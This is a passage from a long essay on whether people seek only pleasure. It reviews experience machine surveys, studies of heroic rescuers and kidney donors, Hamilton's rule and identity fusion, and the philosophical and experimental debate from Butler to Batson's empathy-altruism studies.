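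Weijers also found that participants who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the first offer. He warns that some of these links may be due to chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. The depression result makes sense if people compare the machine with their present life. The virtual reality result fits a suggestion in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that refusal may become less common as the technology becomes more familiar.

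These 2018 surveys asked what would be best for the participant, as did the surveys about a stranger. People's answers are direct evidence about prudential hedonism, but only indirect evidence about what they want. Someone might judge that plugging in would be best for her and still refuse, as Hawkins suspects she would.

### A stranger called Boris

Weijers designed his 2014 scenario about a stranger to reduce the influence of status quo bias. Boris has just found out that someone has been switching him back and forth between real life and a machine without his noticing. He has spent half his life in each, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one for good. Participants have tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than reality, and they have to say what would be best for Boris himself. About 55% picked the machine. (Rowland puts the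 sample at 82, but the notes to Weijers's paper give 77, and 42 out of 77 is exactly 54.5%.)

This is about 40 percentage points higher than the share who accepted Nozick's machine. Status quo bias might account for between a third and a little over half of the difference, based on figures in Weijers's slides for scenarios that lie between the two. Removing distractions from Nozick's story, while still asking people about their own lives, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change targets status quo bias alone, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too.

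Rowland argues that the 55% needn't be hedonists. They may think that contact with reality is good for Boris, but that the machine is better for him overall because it offers so much more pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this view. Far more students preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco, as we would expect if they were weighing reality against pleasure.

To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and would know it. He recruited 81 people on Mechanical Turk, and 73 of them said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

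The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland discusses this problem in a footnote, where he reports that only one of the 73 participants, when asked to explain their choices, wrote that it made no difference. He adds that indifferent people should have picked each life about equally often. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that most participants were indifferent and had no way to say so. But even if they had been given that option, the study would not show how much people value reality, because here too they could choose it without giving up any pleasure.

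In the two surveys about Boris, 10% of respondents chose the machine when it offered him no extra pleasure, and 55% chose it when it offered a great deal more. The share would not have risen in this way if respondents gave no weight to pleasure. But if they gave weight only to pleasure, nearly all of them should have chosen the machine in Weijers's version, which offered the extra pleasure, and 45% chose reality.

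### Pleasure without a virtual world

Most machines in these surveys offer pleasure and illusion together, so someone may refuse the machine only because she objects to the illusion. Hindriks and Douven separated the two by replacing the machine with an *experience pill*, which, somewhat like amphetamines or cocaine, makes a person feel much better without changing what she perceives. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill.

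The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the pill case as a different thought experiment, since the choice is between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's situation, rather than between pleasure and reality. But the pill is arguably the better test of whether people maximise reward, because someone who takes it keeps her family, her work and her contact with the world, and gets the pleasure without anything that would normally bring it. Almost half still turned it down. Some may have been thinking of side effects or addiction, as people do with real drugs, and a hedonist has good reason to avoid both.

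The pill that improved overall functioning was much more popular, at 89%. A hedonist could take this pill too, since better functioning usually makes life more pleasant, but it is less clear why a hedonist would prefer it to one that provides pleasure directly. The difference of 36 percentage points suggests that many people are more willing to change themselves to do things better than to feel better, which is close to Nozick's claim that we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

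Inglis also removed the illusion, but with a machine that gives its user a constant high, like that of heroin, and no other experiences. She described a future in which every sentient being in the world is plugged into one, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking about wireheading, and participants overwhelmingly rejected it. But the question was about the future of the world, not what participants wanted for themselves. A participant who wanted only her own pleasure would have no particular reason to want bliss for every other creature. Inglis put everyone in a machine to stop participants worrying about people left behind. The Encyclopedia suggests this may have had the opposite effect, because people tend to think of moral rules as applying to everyone, and a question about everyone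 may invite a moral answer. Some participants may also have imagined that constant pleasure would be boring, although boredom is hardly compatible with the story.

### Choosing for someone who will never know

Smith objected more generally that people filling in a form can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who is really about to give up her life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, because people think more clearly about what is valuable when they are not in the grip of emotion. The reply may be right about value, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the surveys as evidence about motives, because then it matters a great deal what people would do if the machine were in front of them.

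Fixing this with a real choice is difficult because a person who chooses between a truth and a comforting falsehood knows which one she has chosen. The economists Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte avoided the problem by having people choose for somebody else. Their registered plan, *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), was to recruit 1,500 participants online and let them decide what another participant, Alex, would receive.

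Alex was going to receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Alvin Roth, with either handwritten notes from them to Alex or indistinguishable fakes. Participants knew that Alex preferred the real notes. He would also get an unexpected bonus. In twelve questions, participants chose between the real notes and the fake ones, with up to $50 added to Alex's bonus if they picked the fakes. They answered once for the case where Alex would find out which notes he had, and again for the case where he never would.

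Suppose a participant would give up $10 of Alex's bonus to get him the real notes when he will find out. If she would still give up $10 when he won't find out, she is treating his welfare as independent of his beliefs. If she would give up nothing, she thinks only his beliefs count, and if she would give up $4, she gives some weight to both his beliefs and whether the notes are real. For 1,000 of the participants, the researchers planned to vary how likely Alex thought it was that his notes were real.

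Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as depending on beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both. So 71% gave at least some weight to facts that the person would never discover. Most participants apparently did not think that only experience counts, and according to the registered design, they acted on this at a cost to Alex rather than just saying so.

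There are three reasons for caution. Some participants may have chosen the real notes because they felt obliged to respect Alex's wishes, rather than because they thought he would be better off. The researchers also assume that people choose for others as they would for themselves, but Weijers found that people were more willing to recommend the machine to a stranger than to accept it. The amounts were small, and a person who would give up $10 of someone else's money for a real signature might not give up a lifetime of happiness for a real life.

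The experiment is even weaker evidence about whether the participants were seeking pleasure themselves. The participant knows which notes she chose for Alex, though he may never learn. If she would feel guilty about sending him fakes, a hedonist can say that she spent Alex's money on the real ones to avoid that guilt.

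## How people come to sacrifice themselves for others

The participants who chose notes for Alex had nothing of their own at stake, except perhaps a little peace of mind. Dying to save other people is the hardest kind of choice to explain as reward-seeking, because the person who does it gives up all her future reward.

Suppose a soldier can expect forty more years of life, each bringing him 1 unit of reward on balance. If he dies now, he loses 40 units. If each year counts for 10% less than the one before, he loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or about 9.9 units. All he can gain in return is whatever he feels before he dies. If he feels five seconds of pride, each of those seconds has to be about 62 million times as rewarding as an ordinary one to make up for the discounted loss.

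Steeper discounting would change the result. At the rate Campbell and colleagues estimated in mice, everything after the first five seconds would make up only about 4% of the total, so a little pride could outweigh the rest of his life. But someone who discounted the future this steeply would hardly ever run into a burning house, because the burns would start within seconds. The sum also assumes that he expects nothing after death, but some people who die for a cause expect a reward.

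A hedonist's best answer is that the soldier wants to avoid unbearable guilt. This explains his sacrifice only if the guilt would outweigh everything good in the rest of his life. Suppose it reduced his wellbeing by 3 units in the first year and half as much in each year after that. With the same discounting, the guilt takes away about 5.5 units in total, which leaves him 4.4 units better off alive. He would have to expect guilt that was much worse or hardly faded, and to realise this in the few seconds before he acts.

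Soldiers who cover grenades with their bodies come closest to accepting certain death. In 2006, in the Iraqi city of Ramadi, a grenade landed in front of Michael Monsoor, an American Navy SEAL, on a rooftop. He was the only one near the exit, and two teammates beside him had no time to get away. He threw himself on the grenade and died; they survived. Our accounts of such acts come from survivors and from medal citations written to honour the dead. Soldiers who dive for cover don't get citations, so we know that some soldiers cover grenades, but not how often.

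### Rescuers who say they didn't think

Rescuers who survive can describe their decision. The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree for someone whose safety is not their responsibility. Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, collected 51 statements from press interviews with medallists explaining why they had acted. One medallist, a student who saved a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said she was thankful she could "act and not think about it".

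The researchers mixed these statements with others in which people described a time when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. About 300 online participants rated the statements from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). A computer program also searched the statements for words about holding back, since deliberation often involves restraining an impulse.

| Statements | Average rating | Share containing words about holding back |
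|---|---|---|
| Carnegie medallists | 2.61 | 13.5% |
| People describing intuition | 2.84 | 8% |
| People describing careful reasoning | 6.23 | 40% |

To check whether the medallists had time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute, and the medallists in those cases still described fast, intuitive decisions.

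Their accounts are selective, however. Rescuers who die can't be interviewed, and 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 had died, according to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of research on selfish and selfless behaviour. Rand and Epstein add that reporters choose whom to quote, and that people may misremember such a frightening event or misdescribe how they decided. Bystanders who think it over and stay put never win medals, so if careful thought usually leads people to stay put, most medallists will have decided quickly, even if most people's first impulse is to hang back.

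The rescues in the 2016 figures are also easier for the hedonist to explain than the grenade case. If a rescuer has a 13% chance of dying, her expected loss is about 1.3 of her 9.9 units. If guilt about not helping would make the rest of her life more than 13% less rewarding, the rescue has the higher expected reward. But a person who acts without thinking has not worked this out, so the hedonist has to say that she aims at her own pleasure without deliberating about it.

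People who act fast can still be aware of the danger. Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, saw a man stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery and rushed at him. He later called this instinct, but also remembered thinking that the man could kill him too. A fast response can also be learned. *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, which examines testimonies from the 2019 London Bridge attack, quotes a rescuer called Frost who had taught himself, while growing up in South Africa, to override his fear when someone else was in need.

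Rand and Epstein suggest that helping friends, relatives and colleagues usually benefits people in the long run, so they come to help automatically, even when it could kill them. On this view, past reward leads to sacrifice even though the rescuer expects no reward. The rescuer is then like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they would refuse to eat. But habit can't be the whole explanation. One medallist, aged 70, climbed into a burning vehicle to reach a trapped woman, which he had presumably never practised. Habit might make someone start to help, but he also had to find a way into the vehicle, which suggests that he wanted to get her out.

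### Kidneys for strangers

Giving a kidney to a stranger takes much longer than pulling someone from a car, and donors have many chances to change their minds. Such donations are rare. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper that compares vegetarian children with unusual altruists, cites estimates of about 4,000 in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022. Some of these altruists cite their faith, while others reason explicitly about doing the most good.

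The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 kidney donors and 20 other people while they looked at frightened faces. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a region that helps people recognise fear. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* (2014) links their altruism to greater sensitivity to distress. The sample was small, and *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a 2025 review, describes the evidence on the amygdala as mixed. Studies more consistently find activity in reward-related regions during charitable acts. This may mean that giving feels good, but it doesn't settle whether people give in order to feel good.

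A larger comparison comes from Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*. They studied 347 unusual altruists, including 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 27 Carnegie medallists, alongside 207 other adults. One of their tests measures *social discounting*, the way people care less about others who are less close to them. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100, and choose between keeping money and giving it to someone on the list. The amount that a person will give up for number N roughly follows this formula:

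v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here V₀ is the undiscounted value, and k measures how fast concern falls with distance. For example, if V₀ is $80 and k is 0.05, a person will give up 80/6, or about $13, for number 100. If k is a quarter as large, she will give up about $36. Rhoads and colleagues estimated roughly this difference between people who had given a kidney to a stranger and the comparison group. The medallists did not differ clearly from the comparison group, but there were so few of them that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

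On questionnaires, five of the six groups of altruists scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that involves not exploiting others for personal gain. Four groups, including the medallists and both groups of kidney donors, also reported less personal distress in emergencies. If people took these risks mainly to relieve their own distress, we might expect them to report more of it.

In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people. The donors were more concerned about harm, but not about other moral matters such as loyalty or authority. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the two groups' basic values did not differ.

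The altruists took all of these tests after the donation or rescue, so the experience could have changed them. Rhoads and colleagues doubt that they were just living up to an image of themselves as heroes. In interviews, such people usually say that they are nothing special and that anyone would have done the same. The altruists tested also did not rate their own empathy unusually highly, as we would expect people with a flattering self-image to do.

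### Paying to spare a stranger pain

Kidney donors and medallists are unusual people, but Molly Crockett and her colleagues found signs of unselfishness in ordinary volunteers too, in an experiment reported in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014). According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, they paired up 160 people anonymously and let one member of each pair, the decider, make all the choices. The decider chose about 150 times between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks, such as £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10. The money always went to the decider, but the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the partner in the other half. The shocks were mildly painful, and the researchers adjusted them to each person's pain threshold. They kept the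 decider's choices secret and carried out one of them at the end.

Deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare their partner. They wanted 30p for each additional shock to themselves and 50p for each additional shock to their partner. But when they could donate some of their winnings to charity, they gave away only 20% on average.

The deciders may have paid extra to spare the stranger because they knew how bad a shock was for them but not how bad it was for him, and wanted to be careful in case it was awful. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) favour an explanation of this kind in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. It fits the finding that the most altruistic deciders took longest over choices about the stranger. If it is right, the deciders cared about the stranger's pain, but perhaps no more than about their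 own.

The basic result has held up in later experiments, but the gap was smaller in the 2015 one. Volunteers who took a placebo paid about 10p more per shock to spare the other person than to spare themselves. Those who took levodopa (L-DOPA), which raises dopamine, showed no clear preference for sparing the other person, although the drug's effect was only just statistically significant. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks, in which participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for someone else and 37% when they were for themselves.

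Other experiments show that the effect depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, tested 63 people and again found that they turned down more money-for-shocks offers when someone else would get the shocks. But they turned down the most offers when they would get the shocks and someone else would get the money. People who were reluctant to hurt others for gain were no more willing than the rest to suffer for another person's gain. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found that their 80 participants favoured the stranger when extra shocks earned them money but not when the shocks saved them from losing money.

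This suggests that many participants were following a rule against profiting from other people's pain. That is a real moral motive, and they paid to act on it in secret, but it is weaker than a readiness to suffer in someone's place. None of these experiments let people take shocks to spare someone else the same shocks, which would have been closer to a rescue.

### Why genes for self-sacrifice can spread

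People who die young tend to leave fewer descendants, but the British biologist William Hamilton worked out in the early 1960s when a gene that makes people sacrifice themselves can survive natural selection. Suppose that gene G makes its carrier help another individual. As a result, the helper has C fewer offspring and the recipient has B more. Each offspring inherits its parent's version of the gene, and a share p of the population carries G.

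The *relatedness* of helper and recipient, r, is the chance that they share the same version through common descent. If they do, the recipient certainly carries G. If they don't, she carries it with probability p, like anyone else. So she carries it with probability r + (1 − r)p, and on average that share of her B additional offspring carry it as well. The C offspring that the helper gives up would all have carried it. G becomes more common if its net gain is more than its existing share, p, of the whole population's net gain:

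B[r + (1 − r)p] − C > p(B − C)

This simplifies to (1 − p)(rB − C) > 0. As long as some individuals lack the gene, 1 − p is positive, so the condition is *Hamilton's rule*:

rB > C

*Extended inclusive fitness theory* quotes Hamilton's condition for natural selection to favour a gene G that causes self-sacrifice. The act has to add genes to the pool that contain "G in higher concentration than does the gene-pool itself". Helping a random stranger doesn't meet this condition, however much it helps her, because the genes it adds contain G at the same concentration as the pool.

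A parent and child have a relatedness (r) of 0.5. If we count each life as 1, a parent who dies to save three children satisfies the rule, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 > 1. Saving two children only makes the sides equal, and saving one doesn't satisfy it. But the rule is about future offspring rather than lives. A mother who is too old to have more children has much less to lose by this measure, so saving one child may be enough. For unrelated comrades, r is 0, so a soldier who dies to save them never satisfies the rule, however many there are.

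Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Okasha and Martens (2016) explain in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up. They don't if, for instance, two people can lift a beam off a child together but neither can move it alone. Later versions handle such cases by redefining B and C statistically. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general version applies to every case of natural selection, so it is debatable how much it explains about social behaviour.

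The rule describes which genes spread, not what anyone wants. A mother can save her son without knowing what a gene is, because natural selection can favour parents who love their children for their own sake. It may do this by shaping what parents find rewarding, so that they learn to care about their children. Many parents love an adopted child just as much, although saving that child doesn't spread their genes. *Social discounting of pain* reports that people give more weight to the pain of those closest to them than to their own, and connects this with kin selection. But people may be closest to a spouse or a friend, so their concern evidently depends on closeness rather than shared genes.

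### Repayment and reputation

Helping unrelated people can evolve if they return the help. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers gave the example of a drowning man who has a 50% chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer who runs a 5% risk of dying. If the two later swap places and the rescued man returns the favour, both are better off, because each has accepted a 5% risk and avoided a 50% one. Someone who covers a grenade can't benefit in this way, because he won't be alive to receive help in return.

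Reputation works similarly, except that the repayment comes from people who have heard about the help. A rescuer who survives may gain friends and admirers. If he dies, his family may receive money and respect, which could help his relatives pass on the genes they share with him. Neither repayment nor reputation easily explains why people secretly pay to spare a stranger electric shocks, or give a kidney to someone they will never meet. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that such theories are not enough on their own to explain these sacrifices.

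These theories may still explain where the motive came from. A friend who helps only when he expects help in return is least reliable in the worst emergencies, when help in return is least likely. People therefore have good reason to choose friends who sincerely care about them, and those friends gain from being chosen. Over many generations, this could favour genuine concern for others over calculation. Most people with this concern would never die because of it, so it could benefit people on average even though it occasionally led someone to throw themselves on a grenade.

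### Fighting for people who feel like family

The psychologist William Swann and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse have studied *identity fusion*, a gut feeling of being one with a group. Researchers often measure it by asking people to choose from pictures of two circles, one labelled "Me" and the other standing for the group, which overlap to different degrees. People count as fused if they choose the picture in which the group's circle completely contains their own. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of research on the will to fight, describes this test and links fusion with thinking of fellow fighters as a family.

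In surveys, fused people say they are more willing to fight and die for their group. Some of the research involves people who have risked their lives. According to *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate*, almost half of the frontline fighters surveyed from the 2011 Libyan revolution felt more fused with their battalion than with their own families. Months at the front could have produced this fusion, so the finding doesn't show that fusion made them fight.

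Whitehouse and his colleagues think that shared suffering is one cause of fusion. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* presents a mathematical model in which costly help for a group can evolve if people give it to those who have been through the same experiences. The researchers then surveyed groups including military veterans, members of college fraternities, football fans and martial artists. People who had shared painful experiences with their group tended to be more fused with it, and those who were more fused tended to be more willing to fight and die for it. This may explain why soldiers sacrifice themselves for unrelated comrades, although the model does not show that such help evolved this way.

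Much of the evidence consists of what people say they would do. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that over 70% of the British campaigners surveyed at demonstrations were fused with their side, compared with 41% of the people in Swann's original study. The fused campaigners were more likely to say they would give up their lives for a fellow activist, but that is easy to say at a demonstration, and few people there will ever have to prove it. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) raises the possibility that some strongly fused people accept a deadly risk because they underestimate it, since such people tend to feel invulnerable. In that case they may still be brave, but they are not knowingly giving up their lives for their friends.

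Fusion through shared suffering is also puzzling if people come to value whatever regularly precedes reward. On that view, soldiers who have been through a terrible battle together should associate one another with fear and pain, and avoid each other. Perhaps they learn instead from the relief they feel when a comrade drags them to safety or sits with them afterwards, or, on Byrnes's theory, from the innate reward of having their comrades' approval. If so, each soldier could come to value the others for their own sake, and would still value them when a grenade landed and he could expect no further relief or approval.

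## Whether unselfish acts are pleasure-seeking in disguise

A soldier who has come to value his comrades for their own sake is a counterexample to psychological hedonism. A hedonist has to say that the soldier values them only as a means, whatever he believes. Hedonists and their critics agree that people help one another, sometimes making terrible sacrifices, but disagree about whether helpers ever ultimately want anything besides their own pleasure or relief.

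### The case for hedonism

People have suspected for centuries that kindness is really self-interest. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes the French moralist La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain" from which self-love hopes to gain. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that nobody gives without intending some good to himself.

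One strength of the hedonist view is that it explains kindness by a motive we already know exists, since pleasure and pain obviously move people some of the time. Helping also tends to make the helper feel better, and refusing tends to make her feel guilty. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article on the psychology of helping, mentions that even soldiers who dive on grenades may have acted for such reasons. Their friends' conviction that they had no such motive is weak evidence against this, because people often misjudge even their own motives.

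People also have to compare very different options, such as helping a friend move house and staying in bed, and they need a common scale to do it. Carruthers (2023), a philosopher, reports in *On Valence* that cognitive scientists increasingly think feelings provide this scale, at least for intuitive decisions. A hedonist can readily explain such choices by saying that people imagine each option and pick the one they expect to feel better.

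Hedonism's apparent advantage in simplicity over its rivals is doubtful. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out in *Unto Others* (1998) that hedonists need fewer ultimate desires but more beliefs. A mother who wants her missing son to be safe need only believe that he is in danger and that she can reach him. A hedonistic mother must also believe that rescuing him will make her feel better.

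### Butler's reply

The classic reply to hedonism comes from the Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler, in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that people enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting something they already wanted, so the appetite can't be a desire for that pleasure. Similarly, a man who is delighted that his neighbour has recovered from an illness must have wanted her to recover, because the news would not have delighted him if he had been indifferent.

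Butler also argued against the broader doctrine of egoism. People who want revenge want someone else to suffer, and they may ruin themselves to bring it about. Their desire is neither for their own good nor for anyone else's. If they want that suffering for its own sake, egoism is false even if nobody has ever been kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers reject egoism, largely because of Butler's arguments.

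The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Butler's arguments in teaching materials he wrote for students in 1958. He retells a newspaper story about Abraham Lincoln, who was arguing in a coach that all men act from selfishness when he heard a sow squealing because her piglets were drowning. Lincoln stopped the coach and pulled them out. When his companion asked where the selfishness was, he replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had driven on. Following Butler, Feinberg answers that it is hard to see why the piglets' drowning would have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind if he had cared nothing about them.

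Feinberg thought that egoism attracts people because they confuse two claims. The first is that whenever I act deliberately, I act on a desire of my own. This is trivially true, since I can't act on yours. The second is that whenever I act deliberately, I want something for myself. This claim is substantial and doesn't follow from the first. Whether a desire is selfish depends on what it is for, so Lincoln's desire for the piglets to live would have been unselfish even though it was his own.

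Similarly, the fact that people usually feel satisfied when they get what they want does not show that satisfaction was what they wanted. Feinberg borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James, who noted that a steamship burns coal on every voyage, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. Feinberg also questions whether satisfaction could be the only thing anyone wants. Satisfaction, in this sense, comes from fulfilling a desire, so a desire for satisfaction depends on there being some other desire to fulfil, and the hedonist says there isn't one.

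### Where Butler's argument falls short

Sober and Wilson agree that Butler's conclusion is probably right but deny that he proved it. Some pleasures don't depend on an earlier desire. A person can enjoy the smell of violets she happens to walk past without having wanted to smell anything. Such pleasures also resolve Feinberg's puzzle about satisfaction, because a hedonist can treat pleasure as a type of sensation instead of the fulfilment of a desire.

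The more serious problem is that a desire for something other than pleasure need not be an ultimate desire. If pleasure always requires a desire for something else, such as food, Butler can conclude that hungry people want food. But they may want it because they have learned that eating is pleasant, in which case their desire is instrumental and consistent with hedonism. Likewise, the man with the ill neighbour may want her to recover because he expects to feel better when she does.

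Butler's defenders can ask why someone would feel better when another person recovers if he didn't already care about her. One possible answer is that hearing about her suffering was unpleasant in itself. A passenger on a plane may find a baby's crying almost unbearable without caring about the baby, and may comfort it just to make the noise stop. That passenger would be just as happy with earplugs, so we could test whether people help others for the same reason by seeing what they do when they can escape the unpleasantness without helping.

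Sober and Wilson preferred an argument from evolution. Natural selection favours parents who reliably protect their children. A purely hedonistic parent helps her child only if she feels bad when the child is in danger and believes that helping will end the feeling, and either the feeling or the belief could be missing. A parent who also wants the child to be safe for its own sake has a second reason to help, so she should be more reliable. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that evolution could have given hedonistic parents an innate, unshakeable conviction that helping their children brings relief. Such parents might be just as reliable, so the argument makes it more plausible that parents care about their children's safety for its own sake, but doesn't establish it.

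### Elaine and the electric shocks

Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, studied the question about escape in a series of experiments. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) summarises the early ones. He was testing the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, that feeling empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire to help that person. By empathy he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, which he distinguished from *personal distress*, such as alarm and anxiety.

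The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the best-known experiment, from 1981. Students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, trying to perform a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working with the researchers, who had filmed her in advance. In the video she appeared to be suffering, and after her second trial she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student who was watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

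The researchers varied how much empathy the students felt for Elaine and how easily they could escape. People tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so the researchers gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled out, with answers that showed her values and interests to be either very similar to the student's own or very different. They told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials.

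If students help only to end their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy, whether or not they feel empathy. If empathy makes them want to help Elaine for her own sake, those who feel it should help whether leaving is easy or hard, because leaving wouldn't help her.

| Empathy and escape | If students only want relief | If empathy produces a desire to help | Share who took Elaine's place |
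|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Low empathy, difficult escape | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High empathy, easy escape | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High empathy, difficult escape | Many help | Many help | 82% |

Only the third row separates the hypotheses, and its result strongly favours Batson's. Each group had only 11 students, so the 91% is ten people, but he and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that varied escape in other ways and used a different person in need. However, when they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a lot of empathy tended to leave if they easily could. These students may still have wanted to help Elaine for her own sake, but less than they wanted to avoid pain. This suggests that the concern such experiments produce is modest compared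 with that of kidney donors or people who rush into burning cars.

A hedonist can object that walking out of the room doesn't end the discomfort. Someone who left her own mother in distress would expect to keep thinking about it, and students who felt for Elaine may have expected the same. If so, they had to help to get any peace, as Lincoln said he did. Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this in 2009 by also varying how easily participants expected to forget the person in need. Those who felt empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget her easily.

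### Fear of disapproval

Perhaps the students were afraid that people would think badly of them. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and their colleagues had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. They told some students to read objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt. The students then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

In one version, the experimenter had read the notes and Janet would find out if the student declined. In the other, the student believed that nobody else would read the notes, returned her answer in a sealed envelope, and knew that Janet would learn of the request only if the student accepted. The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time in both versions, so fear of disapproval can't explain the effect of empathy.

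The Encyclopedia points out that a sealed envelope would not keep anything secret from God. Many people believe that a supernatural being watches what they do and may punish them for it. If they also think punishment is more likely when they ignore someone they feel sorry for, they should behave exactly as Batson's students did. This explanation is not far-fetched for religious participants, and repeating the experiments with convinced atheists could test it.

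### Sadness and oneness

The psychologist Robert Cialdini, Batson's most persistent critic, proposed with his colleagues in *Empathy-based helping* (1987) that empathy for a sufferer makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. To test this, they gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants had no reason to expect that helping would make them less sad, and those who felt more empathy did not help more than those who felt less.

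In 1989, Batson's group tried the opposite approach, telling some participants that they would soon watch something that would lift their mood. Those who were merely sad therefore did not need to help to feel better. Participants who felt empathy helped about as much with this promise as without it. The two results support different conclusions, though the placebo in the other study may have had effects beyond holding people's mood fixed, such as distracting them with thoughts about the drug.

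Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) offer a different explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. When we take another person's perspective or feel close to her, we may come to see part of ourselves in her, so helping her is partly a way of helping ourselves. In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They chose how much help to offer, from nothing to a rent-free place in their own home, and rated their feelings. The researchers measured *oneness* by using overlapping circles like those in studies of identity fusion and by asking to what extent the students would use the word "we" to describe the relationship.

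Students who felt more empathic concern offered more help, but this link almost vanished once the researchers took oneness into account. Oneness explained 30% of the variation in helping over and above the other measures, while empathic concern explained less than half a percent. Two further studies, one about people who had died and left orphaned children, gave similar results.

These students only imagined helping. The measure of oneness may also have reflected simple closeness, and people have many reasons for taking in a homeless sister, including a sense of duty. Batson and his colleagues criticised the methods and ran two experiments, in which empathy again led to helping. Maner, Luce and colleagues then controlled for other motives in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping* and concluded that there was still no evidence for altruism.

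Even if Cialdini is right about the statistics, oneness may not make helping selfish. A 30-year-old who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the 70-year-old who spends the money. Nobody who helps an evicted friend believes she is the friend in that sense. Cialdini and colleagues accept this, and say that people merge their identities but don't confuse their bodies or situations. So the helper still wants something good to happen to someone she knows is another person. A feeling of oneness may explain why she cares without being her goal.

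Cialdini and colleagues have a better objection to Batson's overall strategy. He ruled out one selfish motive in one experiment and another in the next, but participants may have helped Elaine to relieve their sadness and helped Janet to avoid guilt. To refute hedonism in this way, an experimenter would have to exclude every selfish motive in the same situation. Batson replied in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, seems able to account for all the results.

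The link between empathy and helping appears robust. William McAuliffe and his colleagues confirmed it in 2018 in a preregistered study of 680 online participants. But it may not extend to every kind of help. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments in which 1,188 people learned by trial and error which choices would benefit someone in need. Making them feel more or less empathy had no effect on how well they learned.

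### Helping without hedonism or altruism

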